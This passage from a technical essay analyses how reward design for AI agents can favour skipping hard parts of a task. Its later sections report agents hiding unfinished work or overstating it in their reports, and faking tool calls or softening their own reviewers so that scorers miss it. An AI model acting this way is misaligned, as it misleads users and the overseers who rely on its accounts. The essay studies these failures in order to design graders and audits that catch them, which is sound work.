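FORK can treat required work as padding if the list omits it, because necessity is judged against the list. Suppose the list contains only the ten modules, and each finished part counts as one unit. An agent that converts all ten correctly earns 1. If it also updates the package file, its precision falls to 10/11 and its reward to about 0.95, so it would score higher by leaving out a necessary part. A designer who penalizes extras therefore needs a more complete list than one who doesn't, or should exempt additions that the starting files clearly support.

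None of these experiments involved agents working with files. For the migration, a grader could check which listed part each file change serves. That should be easier than judging whether a sentence is necessary, since the record shows exactly what the agent changed.

### Penalizing irrelevant additions

Graders can also penalize padding directly. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct answer without excessive or off-topic material. The results for general criteria in the table above suggest that one such rule isn't always enough.

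*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a stronger kind of penalty. Its reward sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and each group includes a failure clause: if the answer does a certain harmful or distracting thing, the whole group earns nothing. Before training any models, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed:

| Edit to the answer | Standard rubric | Groups with failure clauses |
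|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording alone changed an answer's rewards by about one point, so the deletion and the unnecessary test had no clear effect under the standard rubric. A long list of criteria can thus reward an agent for mentioning minor items while barely penalizing it for leaving out the main one. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a related defect in individual criteria, which may reward an answer for mentioning a term even if what it says about the term is wrong.

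Training Qwen3-4B on the standard rubric lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. With the grouped reward, the score fell only to 36.8. Without the failure clauses it was 34.5, a difference small enough to be chance, so most of the improvement seems to come from how the reward combines the criteria. Answers still grew to more than three times their original length. A version trained with half the length limit wrote 42% less but scored only 27.1, so shortening answers wasn't enough to solve the problem.

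### Changing the list during training

A fixed list can become less useful as the model learns to exploit it. One response is to compare the current model's answers with the untrained model's at every step and add criteria for any new faults. In the comparison by Ryu and colleagues, this increased how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's, from 3.1% to 10.6% on the main medical test and from 7.1% to 22.1% on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations. It helped more than the general criteria did, but the answers stayed almost as long as before.

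*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes rewriting existing criteria instead of adding new ones. If a penalty no longer distinguishes between the current answers, a model can broaden it to catch milder forms of the same fault, without changing its purpose or points. For the migration, the model could broaden a penalty for editing unrelated modules to also cover unnecessary wrapper code.

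Current attempts can't reveal a part that every agent skips, so the designer should keep the original requirements and use new attempts only to add to them or make them more precise. Each addition should pass the same fairness test as the original list. All attempts in a group need to be graded with the same version of the list because GRPO compares their scores. If the list changed partway through, one attempt could score higher only because its list was easier.

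## How part scores are combined into one reward

A grader can detect every omission and still reward skipping work, because the reward also depends on how the grader combines the part scores. Suppose an agent is certain to convert modules one to eight of the library migration and has a 0.2 chance of converting each of modules nine and ten. Trying a hard module takes effort worth 0.03 points, whether or not it works, and a failed attempt doesn't damage the other modules.

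Under equal partial credit, each converted module earns 0.1, so an agent that converts the eight easy modules and skips the two hard ones scores 0.80. Trying both hard modules adds 0.04 on average, but the effort subtracts 0.06, so the agent does better by skipping them. If each hard module weighs three times as much as an easy one, trying both adds about 0.086 on average, which is more than the 0.06 subtracted for effort.

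| How the grader combines the parts | Skip both | Try both, before effort | Try both, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partial credit | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Hard modules weigh three times as much | 0.571 | 0.657 | 0.597 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

Here, attempting a hard module is worth the effort once it weighs more than about 1.7 times as much as an easy one. But two hard modules can each be worth at most half of the reward, so if the agent's chance of success on each is below 0.06, no weights can make the attempt worthwhile. The designer also has to find out which parts are hard, and weights based on difficulty can undervalue easy parts that the user needs.

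An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if all ten modules are correct and 0 otherwise. Skipping either hard module scores 0, while trying both has a 0.04 chance of earning the full reward, so the agent no longer gains by stopping at eight. Adding a penalty for effort can change this. If the penalty applies to failed attempts too, trying averages −0.02 and the agent does better by doing nothing. If it applies only to successful attempts, as in *FrogNano*, trying averages about 0.038 and is the better choice. Penalizing failed attempts has another drawback with GRPO. When every attempt in a group fails, their scores differ only by the effort penalty, so training favors the attempts that did the least.

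Neither rule makes up for poor detection of skipped work. If the grader catches every faulty conversion but misses more than 20% of unconverted modules, skipping a hard module scores higher than attempting it under both rules, even when effort carries no penalty.

### The price of all-or-nothing

GRPO learns only from groups in which the scores differ. If p is the chance that one attempt completes the whole task, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is

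$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The formula subtracts the chance that all n attempts succeed and the chance that all n fail. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, use it to estimate how many attempts a designer should sample. For the migration, p is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04:

| Hard modules in the task | Chance of completing it | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 32 | Attempts needed for 90% |
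|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 83% | 99.9% | 11 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 28% | 73% | 57 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 6% | 23% | 287 |

Each additional hard module multiplies the number of attempts needed by about five. Partial credit avoids most of this increase. With eight attempts, there is an 83% chance that some convert module nine and others don't, and partial credit gives the ones that do a higher reward even if none of them finishes the task.

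A mixed group can also be misleading. When one attempt in eight succeeds and the training program divides by the standard deviation, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. One lucky attempt then largely determines what the model learns from the group. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, about 86% of mixed groups of eight contain just one success, compared with about half of mixed groups of 32.

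All-or-nothing rewards also magnify grading mistakes. If each of ten checks wrongly fails correct work 2% of the time, partial credit lowers the score of a perfect attempt by 2% on average, while an all-or-nothing reward rejects 18% of perfect attempts. Faults in the test environment can have a similar effect. Pu and colleagues' training stalled at around 47% success until they made their server more reliable, after which comparable methods reached 73–74%. They can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing false failures.

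### Two results that seem to conflict

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained Qwen3.5-122B to carry out command-line tasks. They first used an all-or-nothing reward, which raised success on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8% to 47.2%. That was still below the 49.4% of a version trained to imitate successful examples. They then switched to counting passed assertions:

$$R = \frac{\text{assertions passed}}{20}$$

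Training with this reward reached 64.0% at the best checkpoint. The divisor is 20 for every task, so passing 10 of 20 assertions earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. This gives harder tasks more weight if they have more assertions, as Yang and colleagues designed theirs to. Similarly, within a task, writing three assertions for module nine and one for each easy module would give module nine three times the weight of an easy module.

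The two runs are a poor comparison of the rewards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs used different tasks and starting models, and that only the counting run had a fix for a technical mismatch between generating attempts and training on them. The counting run started from the imitation-trained model, which was already at 49.4%, while the all-or-nothing run started from the original model at 43.8%.

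The runs also had different critics, which are second models that predict an attempt's score. Yang and colleagues sampled only one attempt per task at each step, so they could not compare attempts at the same task. Training instead used the difference between the actual score and the critic's prediction. They trained the critic in advance for the counting run but not for the all-or-nothing run, where its predictions were worse than a constant guess at 30 of 58 logged steps.

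Pu and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing rewards work well if the agent makes enough attempts. Their method, CANOPY, trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. An attempt earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. With 32 attempts per task, success on new tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. They then retrained the model several times, changing one setting each time:

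| Change to the training | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 77.7% |
| Leave out the hardest training tasks | 73.5% |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% |

The version with eight attempts trained on a quarter as much data, so its 16.4-point fall overstates the effect of having fewer mixed groups. Each result comes from a single training run, and Pu and colleagues consider the 1.8-point difference for partial credit suggestive rather than established. They didn't test partial credit with eight attempts, where it should help most.

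In another matched comparison, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found little difference between the rewards. They trained models to plan trips under rules about budgets, preferences and common sense, changing only the reward and keeping the data, starting models and settings the same. Their dense reward added up scores for partly and fully satisfying the rules.

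| | Yang and colleagues | Pu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | About 15,000 in each run | 90 | About 1,000 |
| Attempts per task at each step | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| Success before training | 43.8% (all-or-nothing), 49.4% (counting) | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| Success after all-or-nothing reward | 47.2% | 79.5% | 60.9% |
| Success after partial credit | 64.0% | 77.7% | 62.8% |
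| Same tasks and starting model for both rewards | No | Yes | Yes |

In the two matched comparisons, results under the two rewards differ by less than two points, and in opposite directions. Much of the 17-point gap in *T1* therefore probably comes from the other changes. But conditions in the matched comparisons also suited an all-or-nothing reward. Pu and colleagues' model attempted the same 90 tasks about 260,000 times in total, and groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps. Wu and colleagues started from a model that succeeded about 20% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight attempts has an 83% chance of containing both successes and failures, although the real figure depends on how success varies between tasks.

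Yang and colleagues say many of their tasks were too hard for the model to complete. A critic can't solve that problem, because when nearly every attempt earns zero, the critic learns to predict zero and the reward doesn't measure partial progress. Counting assertions is a sensible response when there are thousands of such tasks and making 32 attempts at each would take too much compute.

Wu and colleagues also tried switching from the dense reward to the all-or-nothing one during training. This worked best for their two smaller models, at 34.9% and 49.9%, but worst for the 7B model, at 57.0%. A staged reward makes sense in principle because p should rise as the agent improves, making mixed groups more common.

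None of these experiments recorded whether agents skipped the parts they were likely to fail, but the trip-planning results are suggestive. With the dense reward, the 7B model's plans satisfied 96.9% of the common-sense checks, versus 91.4% with the all-or-nothing reward, and the gap was similar for the users' requirements. The rate of complete success was only 1.9 points higher. Partial credit seems to have improved the parts more than the chance of finishing everything.

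### Other choices in T1

Yang and colleagues list two failed reward variants among their contributions but describe them only briefly. They give the formula for one earlier alternative, without results. Under this rule, a complete solution earns a reward of 1, and any other solution earns 0.4 times the share of assertions it passes. If each module has one assertion, skipping modules nine and ten scores 0.32 and trying them scores 0.36 on average. The gain of 0.04 is the same as under equal partial credit, so skipping is still the better choice. The completion bonus makes more difference when success is more likely. At a 0.5 chance per hard module, trying adds 0.19 under this rule and 0.10 under equal partial credit.

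With an additive length penalty, the number of turns still grew past 50. Under the plain counting reward, a smaller model kept taking more turns to pass more tests, while the main model's average rose from about 10 turns to 21 and then leveled off. The models worked longer instead of stopping early, which fits a reward that adds a fixed amount for each additional check passed. The extra work didn't always bring much benefit. On the benchmark's hard tasks, the trained agent succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 30% for the model it started from, though it took about three times as many turns across the whole benchmark.

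With the same counting reward, GRPO did worse than the critic, scoring 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to groups in which every attempt fails. That explanation is weaker for a counting reward, because failed attempts can still pass different numbers of assertions.

A reward based on assertions depends on their quality, so the team used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to audit the training tasks. The audit gave 45% of its weight to the tests, including 20% for whether they matched the instructions and 10% for coverage. It rejected tasks with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, or tests too weak to show that the agent had met the goal. On one pass, it accepted 5,902 tasks, marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. The team then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again.

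The results don't clearly show that this audit helped. After 70 steps, training on the audited tasks reached 61.8% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 59.9% for a larger unaudited set, but repeated tests of a single checkpoint can vary by about three tasks, or 3.4 points. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the scores were 25.5 and 25.4, also after 70 steps. The audited run reached its best result 40 steps later, so longer training may explain its final lead.

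Partial credit also can't reward an attempt that never reaches the grader. To save time, the training program started more attempts than it needed and canceled the slowest. In one step, it canceled 48 of 561 attempts. Yang and colleagues warn that this favors faster tasks. It could also remove attempts that took longer because the agent worked on the hard parts.

### Minimum scores and mandatory parts

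A designer can give partial credit without letting strong parts make up for a missing one. In EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues score each component of a result from 1 to 5. A result passes if it earns at least 85% overall and no component scores below 3.

This minimum score, or floor, hardly affected their results. Removing it changed the verdict on only 5 of 1,463 runs and raised the pass rate from 31.72% to 32.06%. The main reason may be that tasks have only 4.3 components on average. With four equally weighted components, one score of 1 and three of 5 give 80%, which fails even without a floor. With ten, one score of 1 and nine of 5 give 92%, so the migration would pass without module nine if there were no floor.

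Training with a floor also takes less compute than training with a requirement for perfect scores. Suppose the agent has a 0.5 chance of earning at least a 3 on each hard module, compared with a 0.2 chance of converting it fully. It then passes 25% of the time, and a group of eight attempts has a 90% chance of including both passes and failures. The drawback is that a half-converted module passes, which is acceptable only if the user can use one.

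*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with 1,600 attempts in total. Failing a mandatory requirement reduces the whole reward to zero, while other requirements earn partial credit. Every task without further user input requires both making the right main decision and completing the required actions.

The second requirement matters because agents often make the right decision and then don't finish the work. This happened in 173 of the 574 attempts with a correct decision, or 30%. That figure may include actions that agents carried out wrongly as well as ones they never took. Without this requirement, these attempts could have earned credit for the decision.

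In *Bank-World*, as in CRM-Agent-Bench, agents could respect a prohibition without finishing the work. In one task, agents protected confidential information, but Grok 4.7 completed the permitted customer brief in only one of eight attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon completed it in all eight.

Several mandatory requirements together can act much like an all-or-nothing reward. Only 130 of the 1,600 attempts, about 8%, earned partial credit, and the rest scored zero or full marks. All 32 attempts at one task scored zero, so training on them with GRPO would have taught the models nothing.

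Making only some parts mandatory can weaken the incentive to do the others. Suppose module nine is mandatory and the remaining modules earn equal partial credit. Trying module nine then adds 0.18 to the reward on average, well above the 0.03 of effort it takes. But module ten earns credit only if module nine also succeeds, so trying it adds only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.004. The agent should therefore try module nine and skip module ten.

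Even a small penalty for submitting nothing can change when an agent should stop. When Pu and colleagues applied their method to software repair, they gave a reward of 1 for a repair that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, and −0.2 if the agent crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing they could test. A failed repair therefore scores higher than no repair, which can encourage an agent to submit unfinished work before the time limit. Suppose an agent's current repair would fail, and carrying on has a 50% chance of running out of time. Carrying on then raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 10%.

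### Multiplying scores

Multiplying part scores suits tasks where two things both matter. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Scout, to label each step of an agent's work as correct or incorrect. The larger models they tested tended to err in one direction, either flagging too many correct steps or missing real mistakes, while Scout was more balanced.

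A simple accuracy score can hide such an imbalance. Suppose a record has 30 steps, three of them wrong. A model that labels every step as correct gets 90% of the labels right but misses every mistake. If the score instead multiplies the share of mistakes caught by the share of correct steps accepted, this model gets 0 × 1 = 0. The FORK reward for rubric-based answers uses a different formula, but it is also zero when either precision or recall is zero.

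For the migration, the designer could multiply the share of easy modules converted by the share of hard ones. Skipping both hard modules then scores 0, while trying both averages 0.20, or 0.14 after subtracting effort, so trying is clearly better. This product also gives GRPO more to learn from than an all-or-nothing reward. An attempt has a 36% chance of converting at least one hard module and scoring above 0, so a group of eight attempts has a 97% chance of containing both zero and nonzero scores.

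However, an agent that converts all eight easy modules and fails on both hard ones scores the same as one that did nothing. The designer can reduce this problem by replacing the hard share, h, with 0.2 + 0.8h. Skipping the hard modules then scores 0.20, and trying them averages 0.30 after accounting for effort. Multiplying the scores for all ten modules would lose these advantages, because one failure would reduce the total to zero, as under an all-or-nothing reward.

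### Seeing where agents stop

Partial scores can be useful even when they make a poor reward, because they show how much work an agent had done when it stopped. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* divides each of its 46 tasks into subtasks and scores each run by the weighted share of subtasks completed. Across 17 models, 50 runs scored at least 0.95, which counts as a pass, and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. An all-or-nothing grader would give those 90 runs the same score as the 241 runs that scored below 0.05.

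Most failed runs reached the time limit, but in 124 the agent stopped on its own. Of these, 14 had scored at least 0.75, which the benchmark's creators call "false finishes". Models also differed in how far they got before stopping. Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51 when it stopped on its own before passing, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11.

Half of the 14 false finishes came from one legal task, on which seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. They may all have overlooked the same requirement, or the hidden tests may have checked for something the instructions didn't make clear. Reading the failed checks could show whether the models skipped a part or the test was unfair. If the models did skip something, using these scores directly as a reward would give them up to 0.87 for stopping there. A designer could keep the partial scores for diagnosis and make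 the missing part mandatory in the training reward.

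## Grading what the agent says it left undone

Grading also affects whether an agent tells the user about unfinished parts, however the grader combines the part scores. Suppose two agents each convert every module except module nine. In its closing message, one says that module nine still uses the old library, while the other lists only the modules it converted. A grader that relies on the closing message to find gaps takes a point off the first agent but not the second, although their files are identical.

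A separate score for the report helps only if the designer also decides what the task grader may read. If that grader sees the closing message, an agent that admits a gap loses a point that a silent agent may keep. If the grader sees only the files, both agents have the same chance of losing the point, so admitting the gap does not lower the score. But the grader then can't use the admission, which is the easiest way to find the gap, so skipping module nine is rewarded as much as before.

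Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define this kind of concealment formally. Let g be the user's goal, R the agent's final report and τ its trajectory, and let Φ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent conceals a failure when

$$\Phi(R, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

Someone who read only the agent's report would count the task as done, even though the trajectory shows that it wasn't. Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, all now old, on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. When the agents couldn't open the file they needed, the share of answers that didn't mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2.

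This yes-or-no definition is too coarse for the library migration. If an agent admits leaving out module ten but hides that it left out module nine, the report and the trajectory both count as failures, so the definition misses the hidden omission. The grader has to compare the report with the trajectory module by module.

### How often agents admit a gap

Guo and colleagues set tasks that were impossible as given, whereas Smyth and colleagues' file-review experiment, OverclaimBench, used tasks that agents could finish. Across its five scenarios, agents plan a software team's next round of work, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service's security, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service is ready for release. Each scenario involves between 100 and 519 files.

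About two-thirds of the reviews were incomplete. Of these, 80.4% misled the reader, either with a false claim or by not disclosing the missing work. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 59.0%, and highest for GPT-5.6-luna, at 96.2%.

In 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete under the study's lenient standard, the agent still read less than half of the lines. Incomplete reviews are probably less common in everyday work, though. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the file collections large and interconnected partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior.

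They also planted defects in the files and recorded which ones each review missed:

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.4% |
| Left a gap and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left a gap and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 76.8% |

A grader that counted only the defects found would therefore give the lowest scores to the incomplete reviews in which the agent admitted leaving work out. Part of the difference in scores comes from the scenarios, since agents made these admissions more often in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. Even so, training on that count alone would tend to discourage the only incomplete reviews that warned the user.

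More thorough work didn't make agents more open about the gaps that remained. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, other agents that take on parts of the job. Requiring them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reviews still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, so users were better off on average, though less likely to be warned when something was missing.

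Smyth and colleagues didn't test what causes the behavior, but they suggest two explanations. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries of unfinished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents nearly always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Checking reports more carefully would address the first cause. Addressing the second would also require training tasks long enough that agents leave work undone.

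### Matching each claim to the record

To score a report, a grader can compare it with the trajectory and the files. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes the full instructions for a model judge that does much of this. Adapted to the library migration, with a step added for gaps that the report never mentions, the procedure is:

1. Collect every statement in the closing message about what the agent did, what works or what it checked.
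2. For each statement, find the tool output or file that would settle it.
3. Mark the statement as supported, contradicted or unsupported. "All tests pass" is unsupported if the agent never ran the tests.
4. Go through the prepared list of required parts. For each part that is absent or wrong, check whether the message names it.
5. Score the report on steps 3 and 4, and keep that score separate from the task score.

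Without step 4, an agent could leave module nine out of its message and get full marks for accuracy. Transluce's judge accepts a caveat only if it names the specific gap. For example, an agent can disclose that it couldn't test the browser interface by saying so, but if it never ran a test suite, inviting the user to get in touch about any issues isn't enough.

The problem is common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%). They also studied 339 claims that agents conceded were faulty after a user challenged them, and 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent updated a form, ran a successful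 build and reported that all the changes were in place. But it hadn't touched the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page.

Transluce found severe overselling in only 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions it examined. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' figure, which counts any unsupported claim, including a wrong number, because Transluce counted only flagrant or consequential cases, such as a false claim about code that had gone live without proper testing. A training reward should use something closer to the broader count, because an agent that quietly skips module nine on a test branch may never count as a severe case.

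Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the trajectory up to that point and a description of the kinds of discrepancy to look for. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | Unfaithful claims flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% |
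| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The improvement fits the earlier results on giving judges specific things to check, although the two methods also differed in other ways. FaithDetector examines the claims a report makes, so it would need the added step to catch a module the report never mentions.

Even a low rate of false alarms can discourage detailed reports. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the supported claims. If these mistakes are independent, a report with six true claims has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, and a report with 20 has a 36% chance. An agent that lost points for any alarm would do better to write less. Graders could avoid this by deducting points in proportion to the share of claims flagged, or by confirming each alarm with a second check.

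A report score can also reward vagueness. Yang and colleagues propose a test for this but haven't run it: keep the work the same, vary only the report, and see how the scores change. For an agent that has converted every module except module nine, the test might look like this:

| Report | Task score | False claims | Report score should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated: all ten modules use the new library | 9/10 | One | Low |
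| Faithful: nine modules use it and module nine does not | 9/10 | None | Full marks |
| Over-hedged: some modules may still need work | 9/10 | None | Below full marks |

If the grader penalized only false claims, the over-hedged report would score as well as the faithful one, even though the user would have to inspect all ten modules to learn anything. The score therefore needs to measure both the accuracy of the report's claims and the share of important facts it includes.

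### Training agents to admit failure

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task because doing so earns a high reward. To test for this, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model, o3, still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of deception fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

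Smyth and colleagues describe a more specific explanation from the GPT-5 system card, the safety document OpenAI released with the model. In it, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To address this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it had failed.

Three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change. They falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the reader in 93.6%. These figures suggest that learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't reliably teach a model to admit that it left part of a possible task undone. A model can learn to recognize when a missing image stops it from answering, but an unread file among hundreds doesn't stop it. The figures don't show that the remedy failed on the tasks it was designed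 for. OverclaimBench also didn't include o3, so it can't show whether the remedy brought a partial improvement on its tasks.

Another approach is to request the admission in a separate message. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 finishes its answer and then receives a request for a "confession". The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't change the reward for the main answer, so the model can admit to cheating without losing any reward it gained that way.

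In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends partly on how often the model broke instructions. If it broke them in half of the cases, for example, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty could earn a model more reward even when the model can fool the confession grader. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the task grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more on average. When the model is then asked to confess, it could try to fool the confession grader, again with a 50% chance of success, or it could show exactly how it cheated, which is easy to check. Honesty earns more as long as the grader accepts true confessions more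 than half the time.

If the confession grader misses 70% of the skipped work that agents hide, a false claim that everything is finished succeeds 70% of the time. But an agent that admits it skipped module nine can point to the line that still loads the old library, and a grader should be able to confirm that almost every time.

OpenAI tested the idea on a model writing sentences with specified numbers of words, using a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count was. During training, the judge became less accurate at detecting these failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all of them. Because the same weak judge graded both, this is good evidence that some failures are easier to admit than to keep hiding. The experiment was small,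 though, and a wrong word count is easy to verify once the model points it out.

Confessions have two limits that matter for omissions. First, OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, such as a model not realizing it had made a mistake. The model writes its own list of instructions, so an agent that never noticed the package file needed updating would probably leave it out of both the work and the confession. Second, a confession doesn't change the main reward, so the agent gains just as much by skipping work, and its ordinary closing message can still mislead the user. If the designer lowered the task score because of a confession, the agent would be penalized for confessing. It is safer to collect confessions, find the parts that agents often admit to skipping, and add checks for those parts to future tasks.

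### Figures from system cards

AI companies have begun to report in their system cards how often their models make false claims about finished work. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 says that 4.6% of its summaries of coding work were dishonest, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and misled the reader in 40 of those. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests use different tasks and probably count different things as dishonest. But a low rate on one kind of summary is weak evidence about how a model reports a large, unfinished review.

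OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader measure. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That category covers much more than false claims of completion, so the figure doesn't show how much those changed. Progress on honesty also isn't always steady. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, though its example involves instructions to assert something false, not an agent hiding unfinished work on its own initiative.

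### When admitting a gap becomes an easy way out

If graders give too much credit for admitting that work was left undone, an agent may stop trying and simply admit it. A disclosed gap should therefore score above a hidden one but below finished work. How far below depends partly on how graders treat honest failures.

Suppose an agent tries to convert module nine, fails, puts the original module back and says so. The user ends up with the same files as if the agent had never tried. If the grader deducts the same amount, L_d, in both cases, and the attempt costs c in effort, trying scores higher when

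$$p > \frac{c}{L_d}$$

where p is again the chance of success. With an effort cost of 0.05, the agent should try whenever its chance is above 5% if L_d is 1, above 10% if L_d is 0.5, and above 50% if L_d is 0.1. If L_d is 0.05 or less, trying never scores higher. A moderate deduction therefore leaves a strong incentive to try, provided that an honest failure costs no more than an honest skip. In the earlier example, where a detected failure always lost a full point, reducing the deduction for disclosed gaps discouraged attempts much more.

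Agents can also present unfinished work as a reasonable decision. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes making Claude Opus 4.5 work through an exit checklist, which included checking that it had followed the instructions. The agent often fixed some problems and skipped the remaining steps, so he had to make it restart the whole list each time. It recorded unfinished work as a limitation or a future task instead of doing it. If he gave agents a budget, they used it as a reason to stop early. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to make the results worse overall, because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps.

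AI reviewers often accepted the agent's excuses. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a milder review. As a precaution, the grader's designer should write the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer should mark a part as absent before it reads any explanation, and accept a reason only if the request or the files support it. For example, it could accept a project note that marks module ten for deletion, but not a time limit that nobody set.

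The grader must also decide how prominent an admission has to be. Transluce's judge accepts a brief mention of a gap anywhere in the same message. Greenblatt found that agents often mentioned gaps in a low-key limitations section, in wording that didn't make clear they had skipped part of the task. For training, it seems better to require the agent to name the missing part and say plainly that it isn't done, next to any claim of completion. Otherwise agents could learn to write admissions that satisfy the judge but that users overlook.

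Similar problems can arise with any imperfect checker. Yang and colleagues warn that training against their detector could teach agents to evade it. They cite a model that simulated the output of software tools and learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate. An agent might also alter the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their trajectories, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The system that runs the tools should therefore record tool calls somewhere the agent can't edit.

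### How many attempts to audit

Checking every report closely may cost too much, but a designer can audit a random share of attempts. In a deep audit, the grader opens every relevant file, goes through the full list of parts and compares the report with the trajectory. Let a be the share of attempts audited, d_o the ordinary grader's detection rate for hidden gaps and D the detection rate in an audit. If the audit replaces the ordinary grade, the overall detection rate is

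$$d = (1-a)\,d_o + a\,D$$

Suppose the ordinary grader finds 30% of hidden gaps and an audit finds 90%. Auditing one attempt in five raises the overall detection rate from 30% to 42%.

That isn't enough to make honesty pay if hidden and disclosed gaps both lose one point. Even if the designer audited every attempt, a silent agent would lose 0.9 points on average and an honest one would lose 1. An audit therefore needs a larger deduction, M, for a gap that the agent concealed. If the ordinary grader still deducts one point for a gap it finds, disclosure scores higher when

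$$a > \frac{L_d - d_o}{D M - d_o}$$

With the same detection rates, the required audit shares are:

| Deduction for a concealed gap found in an audit | If a disclosed gap loses 1 point | If a disclosed gap loses 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 33% |
| 2 | 47% | 13% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 2% |

The quality of the audit matters more than the quality of the ordinary grader. With a deduction of 5 for concealment and 1 for disclosure, the required share rises only from 17% to 20% if the proportion of hidden gaps the ordinary grader finds drops from 30% to 10%. It rises to 32% if the audits find only half of the hidden gaps.

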